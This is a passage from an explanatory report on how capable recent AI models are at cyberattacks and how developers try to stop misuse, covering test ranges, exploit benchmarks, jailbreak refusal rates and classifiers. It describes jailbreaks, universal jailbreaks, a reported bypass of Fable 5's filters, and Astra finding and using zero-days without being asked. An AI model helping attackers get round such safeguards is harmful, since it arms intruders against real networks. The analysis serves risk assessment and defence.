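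AISI also says that the results could understate what the models can do, because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human steering the agent might have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true only of what the models can do on this range, and their success rate against a real company with an alert security team could be far below 100%.

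The NCSC's Haigh called the result a significant step up and thought that some British company networks might now fall to the newest models, but he said it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He concluded that organisations should treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This seems about right, because the test undermines any plan that assumed an attacker would need a skilled team to get through a decent network, though it doesn't show that good defences fail.

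### What have other testers found?

AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in China released in June 2026, tests the two halves of an attack separately. The web tasks involve breaking into web applications and cover 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real programs. The network tasks involve spreading through a network from a foothold inside it and use eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks.

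Those figures come from the hardest setting, in which an agent gets only the address of its target. In the easiest setting, the testers also tell it which pages are vulnerable and how for web tasks, and give it a map of the network and name some of the known flaws for network tasks. Even with this help, GPT-5.5 failed most tasks, solving 33.0% of the web tasks and 46.3% of the network tasks.

AgentCyberRange fills some of the gaps in Zero Energy. Some of its networks have antivirus software, decoys or a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour. The agents altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines, but they also left warning signs, and their results varied from one run to the next. Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents couldn't yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. They published the whole benchmark, so other researchers can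 check its results more easily than those from AISI's ranges, but later models may learn the published answers in training.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton drew a more dramatic conclusion from its own test, declaring in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that "autonomous offensive cyber has arrived". It urges the United States to speed up its work on AI for attack and defence. Booz Allen is a major US government contractor and stands to gain if the government takes this advice, so its test results deserve more weight than its conclusion or its advice.

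The firm had 18 American and Chinese models attack a company-style network and scored each on its Cyber Weapon Index. The index averages two scores, one for finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs without the source code and one for how far the model gets through seven stages of an attack, from scanning the network to controlling the domain. The firm ran the attack with and without giving the model login credentials, and took its scores from the network's logs rather than the models' accounts. Claude Mythos scored 74 for finding vulnerabilities and 86 for the attack, giving it an index of 80.

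All but one of the 18 models got into the network. Two got as far as obtaining credentials, four more moved between machines, and four reached full control of the domain. Yet Booz Allen says only one model can carry out the full attack. Most likely, the firm requires a model to do more than reach the last stage once, for example to succeed both with and without credentials. These results are from the original round, and Booz Allen has since added newer models and revised the rankings.

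The two tests' results are more alike than their conclusions. In both, models could carry out parts of an attack, but few or none could reliably complete a whole one. Booz Allen's headline is based on the best model, while Liu and colleagues reported average success over many tasks. If one model in 18 can finish an attack, it's fair to say both that autonomous attacks are possible and that most models can't reliably carry them out.

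In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two or three attempts out of ten. It also solved about a third of the network tasks in AgentCyberRange. The similarity between these rates may be a coincidence, because the first counts complete attacks along a planted route and the second counts separate tasks. Both results suggest that the model could succeed at a serious attack, but not reliably.

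The sharper disagreement is between AISI and Irregular, because both tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On Zero Energy, a network that AISI calls hardened, the same model succeeded in every completed run. AISI and Irregular probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had an important Windows protection switched off and a router that let the models in, and Irregular's toughest targets may have had no such openings. Different harnesses or token budgets could also explain some of the difference in results. Until someone runs the model on both sets of targets under the same conditions, it would be a mistake to treat the Zero Energy result as proof that hardening no longer works.

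### How fast are the models improving?

A range tests a model on one network. To measure the trend, AISI uses a large set of narrower tasks and calculates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert an hour.

AISI's estimate of the growth rate has risen quickly. In November 2025 it calculated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and the UK government repeated the figure the next month in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival in late 2024 of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length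 before they answer. The horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with about 2.8-fold at the older one, and about 34-fold in two years, compared with eightfold.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying in May that it was unclear whether this was "an isolated break" or the start of a faster trend. The February estimate allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, but recent models need several times as many to solve some tasks, so the horizons probably understate what an attacker who allowed more tokens could get from these models. The tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models properly.

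The Zero Energy result doesn't establish which trend is right, because a single range doesn't give a time horizon. It does make it less likely that Mythos Preview was an isolated break from the trend, since GPT-6 Astra solved a much harder range within five months. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI's forecasts were also repeatedly too low, even though the institute raised them throughout 2026.

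AISI now says there is "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". This is a weaker claim than predicting that the acceleration will continue, and one year of fast progress is a short record for projecting the next. But a forecaster whose estimates have been too low several times in a row should probably expect the next one to be too low as well, and anyone planning a network's defences for 2027 would be unwise to assume that attackers' models will be no better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

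## Are the models better than earlier tools at breaking real software?

AISI's ranges are simulated, but real company networks mostly run the same widely used programs. A newly found flaw in one of these programs adds an edge to the attack graph of every organisation that uses it, even those that install every update on the day it appears. The threat therefore depends heavily on how well the models can break software that nobody has deliberately weakened.

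AI models are clearly better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Static analysers check source code for known patterns of mistakes, and fuzzers feed a running program odd inputs until something goes wrong. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that AI tools find significantly more than any traditional analyser did. He is the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of devices. An AI tool can detect when code doesn't do what its comment describes, or when it breaks the rules of a protocol it is supposed to follow. Stenberg hasn't seen an AI tool report a new kind of flaw, though, only more examples of known kinds.

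The argument about hype concerns the narrower question of how much better the newest models are than those from a few months earlier.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Suppose a program copies part of a network message into a space that holds 96 characters, and never checks the length. A model that finds the missing check has discovered a vulnerability. To exploit it, the model must also work out what a longer message would overwrite, and use that to make the program run the attacker's instructions instead of just crashing. The exploit must also get past several protections that modern systems have against such attacks.

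Anthropic ran an experiment that separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with the newer Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got partway on another 29. Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, so the improvement was entirely in exploit development. The gap is large, though Anthropic was testing its own product, on flaws that Mozilla has since fixed.

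People who say cheaper models can do what Mythos Preview does are usually talking about finding vulnerabilities, while the best evidence that it is a leap comes from writing exploits. Both views can be right, and much of the argument about hype consists of people answering a claim about one skill with a claim about the other.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into an index called the Cyber-ECI. It adapted the method from its general index of AI capability, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

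The version of Mythos Preview released in April scored about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Two of the benchmarks that contributed most to the jump directly measure how well models build exploits. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to build an exploit with the usual protections switched on. It earns credit for each of 16 capabilities, and full marks if it can make V8 run arbitrary code. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, but it switches the protections off. ExploitGym estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws could lead to full code execution, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score.

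*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester, reports that Mythos Preview achieved the top result on 16 to 18 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Mythos Preview also cost much more to run.

Many people thought the two models were about equal, partly because some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already scored close to the maximum. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes this as a general problem with fixed tests, and quotes a Stanford report on evaluations that were meant to last for years but are "saturated in months".

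Many of the index's scores come from the developers' own publications, and the wide interval means the size of the lead is very uncertain. But even a three-month lead is a real advance in a field where AISI thinks abilities double in under five months. The Firefox experiment also suggests a real advance.

### More skill or more money?

The best models score close to the maximum on every benchmark Epoch AI found for discovering flaws in source code, so it looked instead at public vulnerability records in a shared catalogue called CVE. Its count, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), covers 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project. The number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

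The rise began just as Mythos Preview reached the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers do. It could reflect a model that is much better at finding flaws, more funding for the search, or both. Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort.

A company might spend £10,000 a month looking for flaws with an older model and find ten, then spend £50,000 a month with a better model and find 36. But the older model might have found just as many with the larger budget. To separate skill from spending, a test would have to give both models the same code and budget.

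Some of the counts show which model found the bugs. The Firefox team fixed 423 security bugs in April, according to the penetration tester's review, and Mythos Preview found 271 of them. But we don't know how many of the 271 Opus 4.6 would have found if Mozilla had used it as intensively. AI models were already getting better at finding vulnerabilities very quickly before Mythos Preview existed. Opus 4.6 had found over 500 in open-source software by February, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, while AI-found flaws had numbered in the single or double digits through most of 2025.

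The largest count of vulnerabilities is also the least checked. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May and judged 1,726, or 90.8%, to be real. If the same share of the rest are real, the total is nearly 21,000, but that assumption is doubtful unless the firms reviewed a representative sample.

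Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tried to compare Mythos Preview directly with other models on one kind of web flaw, which lets one user open another user's records. Mythos Preview came 15th out of 17 for the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) did better for $4.29 a run. However, Semgrep scored Mythos Preview by a different method from the others, and ran it inside a product that was also looking for many other kinds of flaw. The result is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is worse at finding flaws, but a model far ahead of the rest should probably have done better.

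Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were very good too. It thinks the main gains were fewer false alarms and better judgements of how serious each flaw was. These gains may still matter a great deal in practice, because the main constraint is often how much time people have to check the reports.

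A model that can write exploits also raises fewer false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills, but progress in exploit development makes discovery more useful.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The best-known argument against a leap in finding vulnerabilities came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, gave small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code for vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased.

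All eight models spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. Their results varied much more on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model worked out the whole problem, another got partway, and one called the code robust. Fort concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model, since a good harness could use cheap models to search everywhere.

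But AISLE had already done the hard part of discovery by choosing which code to examine. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and AISLE gave the models one short function with some context and, in the OpenBSD case, a hint about what to consider. Fort acknowledges this and says his results are an upper limit on what these models would achieve in a search without help.

He later published a test that weakens his argument. A reader had noticed that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability after the FreeBSD code had been fixed. AISLE gave the fixed code to seven models, mostly three times each. The models correctly classified it as safe in 6 of 19 attempts, and only one was right every time.

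False alarms can ruin a search even at a much lower rate. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which five contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all five but wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones will produce about 200 false alarms, so someone has to check about 205 reports to find five real flaws. The same model would get a perfect score on a test that included only the five flawed functions, because such a test can't measure false alarms.

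Semgrep did not side with AISLE, although its founder thinks the alarm over Mythos Preview exceeds the evidence. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, allowing each model eight attempts per file. None of the 80 attempts was completely right. The models did better when they saw only the flawed function. All three of the leading American models then identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, but on OpenBSD the best of them usually found only part of the problem.

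Semgrep's result is a little less negative than its summary suggests. GPT-5.4 named the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight whole-file attempts. If it has a 25% chance each time, ten independent attempts would include at least one such success 94% of the time, which supports Fort's plan to search widely with cheap models. But seven or eight of the ten would typically give some other answer, and the searcher wouldn't know which to believe.

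A harness can cut code into small pieces and show each one to the model, which makes the task closer to recognising a flaw than finding one. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes such a test, in which GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 reproduced some of the results Anthropic had showcased. So older models with a good harness can do part of what Mythos Preview does with a simple instruction. The evidence doesn't show that they can do all of it, or do it with as little human checking.

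### What happened with curl

The sceptics' other main evidence is Stenberg's experience with curl. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code for him in May and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes, of which probably a dozen or more were for vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", but stressed that all modern AI models are good at finding flaws.

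Curl still had plenty of vulnerabilities left to find, and one scan with Mythos Preview missed many of them. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort says that AISLE found six more after the Mythos scan. In November, in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg put the number confirmed so far in 2026 at 81, whereas the project had published only 188 in its entire history up to May. These figures count against the usual reply that little was left to find because curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world.

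This was only one scan of curl, which a third party ran for Stenberg. It shows that Mythos Preview doesn't find everything in a single pass, and it is evidence against the stronger claims of superhuman discovery. It isn't evidence about exploit development, which nobody tested on curl.

Anthropic has since scanned curl again through a free service for open-source projects, but hasn't said which model the service uses. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities in early November, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created a vulnerability.

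The models are still bad at telling vulnerabilities from other problems. About 91% of the reports pointed to a real problem, but only 11% described what curl's maintainers, who had recently raised their standard, would call a vulnerability. The outside firms that reviewed Anthropic's earlier findings accepted 90.8% of them as vulnerabilities, but those projects' maintainers might accept fewer.

Every report that curl has received in recent months involved AI in some way. Stenberg says that made-up reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that his problem now is a flood of good ones.

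### Is the ability unique to one model?

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) said that the people who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. He also called the launch "very much a PR play", and he often appears on lists of people who think Mythos Preview was hype.

Schneier argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that there was no reason to think Mythos Preview was unique and that it was unclear how large an advance it represented. He relied partly on AISLE's test, which is weak evidence for the reasons given above. According to the penetration tester's review, Schneier is apparently an adviser to AISLE.

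Schneier's conclusion has held up better than the evidence he gave for it. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on many tests within weeks, and OpenAI had a much stronger model by September. This isn't reassuring, because if several companies can build such a model, restricting any one of them gives defenders less time. Schneier expects many attackers to gain abilities far beyond their own skill.

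Schneier also pointed out that defenders have an advantage, because they only have to find a flaw to fix it, while attackers must also build an exploit. Models therefore help defenders more as long as they are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. He expected this advantage to shrink, and the large gains in exploit development since then would have that effect.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

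A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in two ways. The first is to build zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened systems without human help, which requires both finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, which mainly tests planning.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

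Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI didn't fully trust this result, because the software flaws it tests were public and the model might have learned about them in training. So OpenAI assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on these and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reproduces OpenAI's figures. Both scores are far lower than on the original benchmark, but the relative gap between the models is wider. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days without being asked to and used them in an exploit.

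OpenAI's experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an exploit that could escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer. On the operating system, it combined several new flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, used a different test called FrontierCyber. Each of its 226 challenges gives the model an objective involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no intended route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

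| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Who produced the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits for Firefox flaws | Opus 4.6: 2 | Mythos Preview: 181 | Anthropic, the developer |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% | OpenAI, the developer |
| 20 newer V8 flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 39.0% | OpenAI, the developer |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | GPT-5.6 Sol: 14% | GPT-6 Astra: 63% | Irregular, working with OpenAI |
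| FrontierCyber, Medium | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15% | GPT-6 Astra: 30% | Irregular, working with OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol: 17% | GPT-6 Astra: 39% | Irregular, working with OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% | Irregular, working with OpenAI |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The labels are Irregular's predictions, and they evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for the models. The overall improvement, from 15% to 38%, is probably more informative than any single row.

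Irregular gives three examples of the zero-days that Astra found in real products, and they differ a lot in how much harm they could do. In a widely used database system, the model's exploit let it run its own code on the server. It did something similar in the engine of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another exploit to escape it. The third flaw let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it only had permission to read.

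Irregular's attack-scenario benchmark, CyScenarioBench, allows a rough comparison between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. Epoch AI's June review lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. According to the review, Irregular confirmed that results from different developers were comparable. Unless the benchmark has changed since then, Astra is well ahead of both Mythos models.

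The published evidence doesn't settle whether Astra deserves the "Critical" label. OpenAI has good evidence that Astra can sometimes break well-protected software, but the label requires that it can do so for "many" systems, and the expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. *Path to Astra* also doesn't explain how much OpenAI's experts steered the model, which matters because the definition rules out human intervention. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

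OpenAI was still probably right to apply the label. Calling a dangerous model safe would be a much worse mistake than calling a safe model dangerous, and the label obliged the company to add safeguards. The label is less convincing as a factual claim that Astra can break into most well-protected systems by itself. The best outside support for that claim came three months later from AISI, whose Zero Energy result concerns the planning half of the definition. No independent tester has published an equally demanding test of the other half. Such a test would require a model without its safeguards to find and exploit new flaws across many hardened products.

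## Can developers keep attackers from using the model?

The most alarming test results came from models with their safeguards off or relaxed. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, and OpenAI notes that its published exploit scores for Astra reflect the access it gives vetted security workers, which is wider than ordinary customers get. An attacker with an ordinary account has to get past several layers of protection to get similar results. Developers check who the user is, train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Someone who stole the model's files would bypass all of these protections, so developers also have to guard the files.

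### Vetting the users

The simplest safeguard is to withhold the model from the public. From 7 April, Anthropic let only its Project Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. A criminal without a partner's login couldn't get access through clever prompting. But most defenders couldn't use the model either, and curl's lead developer had to rely on someone else's access for his first scan. Withholding a model also achieves less once a rival sells something similar, as OpenAI soon did with GPT-5.5.

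OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a trusted access scheme called Daybreak that sorts users into tiers. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Members of the Daybreak Blue tier must also turn on extra security for their accounts.

OpenAI tested how much the Daybreak Blue tier changes what Astra will do. With the tier, the share of requests Astra completed rose from 2.4% to 92% for building proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for red-team exercises. But on a separate set of advanced requests that go beyond the tier's intended purpose, Astra completed only 3.5% even with the tier.

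A higher tier, Daybreak Red, covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development. In November, OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find vulnerabilities and test how attackers could exploit them. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to help build working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

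A stolen Red account would therefore be valuable to attackers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes the industrial security company Dragos, which tested OpenAI's safeguards in a laboratory using the more permissive models. Dragos put a model on a mock power plant network with almost no instructions, and the model found two zero-days in engineering software. The threats OpenAI says it plans for include hijacked accounts and trusted users who go beyond their approved work. By default, OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, so a thief would need more than a password. This restriction does less to stop a dishonest employee who is already on an approved network.

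Access checks also limit defenders who can't pass them or haven't yet. With standard access they can look for flaws, but the model will rarely help them prove that one is exploitable. OpenAI also restricts access in what it considers high-risk jurisdictions, which affects honest researchers there too. Money is also an obstacle for small organisations, although OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources.

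### Training the model to refuse

If a user gets past the first layer, the model may still refuse, because developers train it on harmful requests and reward it for declining them. An attacker may respond with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI's documents confirm press reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI had other AI models write a fixed set of prompts designed to get past its earlier models. Half came from a model not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker. OpenAI then turned off the filters that customers would face and counted how often each model refused to give unsafe help. The margins of error suggest that the set had a few hundred prompts.

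| Model | Cyber jailbreaks refused | 95% interval | At least one success in ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% | 59% |

The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, because the prompts were written to defeat its predecessors. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are to be expected for this reason. A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses legitimate requests. OpenAI suspects that this may explain some of the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family.

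Real attackers read a refusal and try something else, rather than working from a fixed list. OpenAI ran a second test with attackers that adapt over a conversation, and gave a model credit only if it resisted every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

The improvement may not carry over to later models. In November, OpenAI changed how readily GPT-6.2 Astra refuses high-risk requests after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The more capable model therefore seems to have been easier to jailbreak at first.

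### What ten attempts would achieve

An attacker can keep trying, even against a refusal rate of 91.5%. If attempts are independent, Astra refuses ten in a row with a probability of 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%, so at least one of the ten succeeds about 59% of the time. Across the 95% interval for the refusal rate, that chance ranges from 44% to 71%.

Bans lower this figure. Suppose OpenAI closed an account after its third refused jailbreak (the real thresholds vary and aren't public). An attacker would have only a 23% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and would go through a little over four accounts, on average, for each success. That is a serious obstacle if every account requires a new identity document, but a trivial one if an email address is enough. A ban that comes after a success still limits how long the attacker can use the jailbreak.

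The assumption of independence matters even more. If the ten attempts are all variations on one idea, they will mostly fail together, and the chance of success will be closer to 8.5% than to 59%. But correlation helps the attacker once a prompt works, because the same prompt will probably work again the next day and for other people.

Suppose an attack takes several steps, and the attacker needs help with five requests that Astra would normally refuse, with one try at each. If the attempts were independent, the chance that all five succeed would be about 1 in 225,000. But an attacker who had found a universal jailbreak, which works on many different prohibited requests, would get through all five. So the average refusal rate matters less than whether a universal jailbreak exists, how long it takes to find and how fast the developer blocks it.

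Adding a filter that caught 90% of the attempts that got past the model's refusals would cut the attacker's chance of success over ten attempts from 59% to about 8%, provided the filter and the model failed on different prompts. But a prompt that hides its purpose well enough to get past the model may get past the filter too. In its work on biological misuse, OpenAI trains the refusals and the filters separately so that they are less likely to share weaknesses.

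### Filters, and why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

The filters are mostly smaller AI systems called classifiers. OpenAI's work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to hacking, then a slower model rates how dangerous the responses are and blocks the most dangerous ones. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, and can pause an answer for checking before the user sees the rest. For users outside the trusted access scheme, the filters also restrict large-scale vulnerability research and the chaining of exploits, which were the most worrying skills in the tests described earlier.

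Filters stop a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. That figure doesn't separate attackers from security workers, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards create friction for harmless users. OpenAI lets these users retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

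Anthropic makes the trade-off more openly. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter then usually reaches only something harmless.

This approach allowed Anthropic to sell a model with abilities it had previously kept for partners. On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted launch of Mythos Preview, it released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 had an unusually large safety margin and went on general sale.

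Three days later, Anthropic suspended both models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

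Anthropic argues that the jailbreak gave attackers very little. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models that could do the same, which makes the claim fairly easy for others to check. It is harder to judge whether the government was wrong to act before anyone had done those tests, because a bypass discovered within three days of launch could have been the first of many.

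The suspension hurt defenders more than attackers. Mythos 5 had gone only to vetted defenders, and the suspension cut them off too. On 26 June, a group of American organisations got approval to use it again, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

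The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, have since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first of these. A universal jailbreak circulating online could score high on all four.

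### Have testers found universal jailbreaks?

OpenAI ran automated searches for new jailbreaks against the Astra model and its safeguards together. One part of this effort used about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, but the searches found new ones that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI says it has put measures in place against these.

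OpenAI also hired four private companies to attack the safeguards. A jailbreak counted as serious only if it got the model to give forbidden help and left it able to use its skills, since some jailbreaks degrade a model's answers so much that they are useless. The testers could see which layer had blocked them, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't know. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

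This is encouraging, but GPT-5.6's record is a reason for caution. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks in that model, yet AISI found some in every round of testing before launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's findings by the security vendor Penligent. A skilled outside team may look in places that a developer and its contractors don't. Astra is much better at refusing than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is safest to assume that universal jailbreaks for it exist and that finding one takes expertise and time. Anthropic says much the same about its own models, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

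These safeguards therefore work best against people who can't find a jailbreak themselves and don't know anyone who can. They are much weaker against a government agency or a well-funded gang.

### Watching accounts, and the problem of split tasks

The contractor who looks after Pellow Garden Furniture's computers might ask a model which machines accept remote logins, what an error message from one of them means, and whether an old password still works anywhere. These are ordinary questions for the job, but an intruder in Pellow's network would want the same answers. Only the contractor has Pellow's permission, and no filter can detect that from the text of the request.

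Many requests in security work are dual-use, meaning they can serve both defenders and attackers. According to OpenAI's threat assessment, a user can also combine individually permissible steps across different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. When a contractor and an intruder make the same request, a filter that checks each request separately must either obstruct the contractor or help the intruder.

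Developers try to identify attackers by looking at an account's behaviour over time. OpenAI's monitoring can refer an account for closer automated review and sometimes human review. Repeated attempts to chain exploits count against a user even if no single request would. But an authorised penetration test follows the same steps as an attack, so even a complete record may not show which one the user is carrying out. Developers also can't see what the user asked another company's model.

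Monitoring also produces false alarms. If one account in a thousand belonged to an attacker, and monitoring flagged 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, about ten of every eleven flagged accounts would belong to innocent people. This is a good reason to keep outright bans for the clearest cases. OpenAI can instead watch an account more closely, switch it to a stricter version of the model that refuses most dual-use work, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each end user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

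OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool", but unlike refusals and filters, it penalizes failed attempts. Its weakness is that a ban may come only after the attacker has what they need, and developers have caught some misuse only once it was under way.

### Guarding the model's weights

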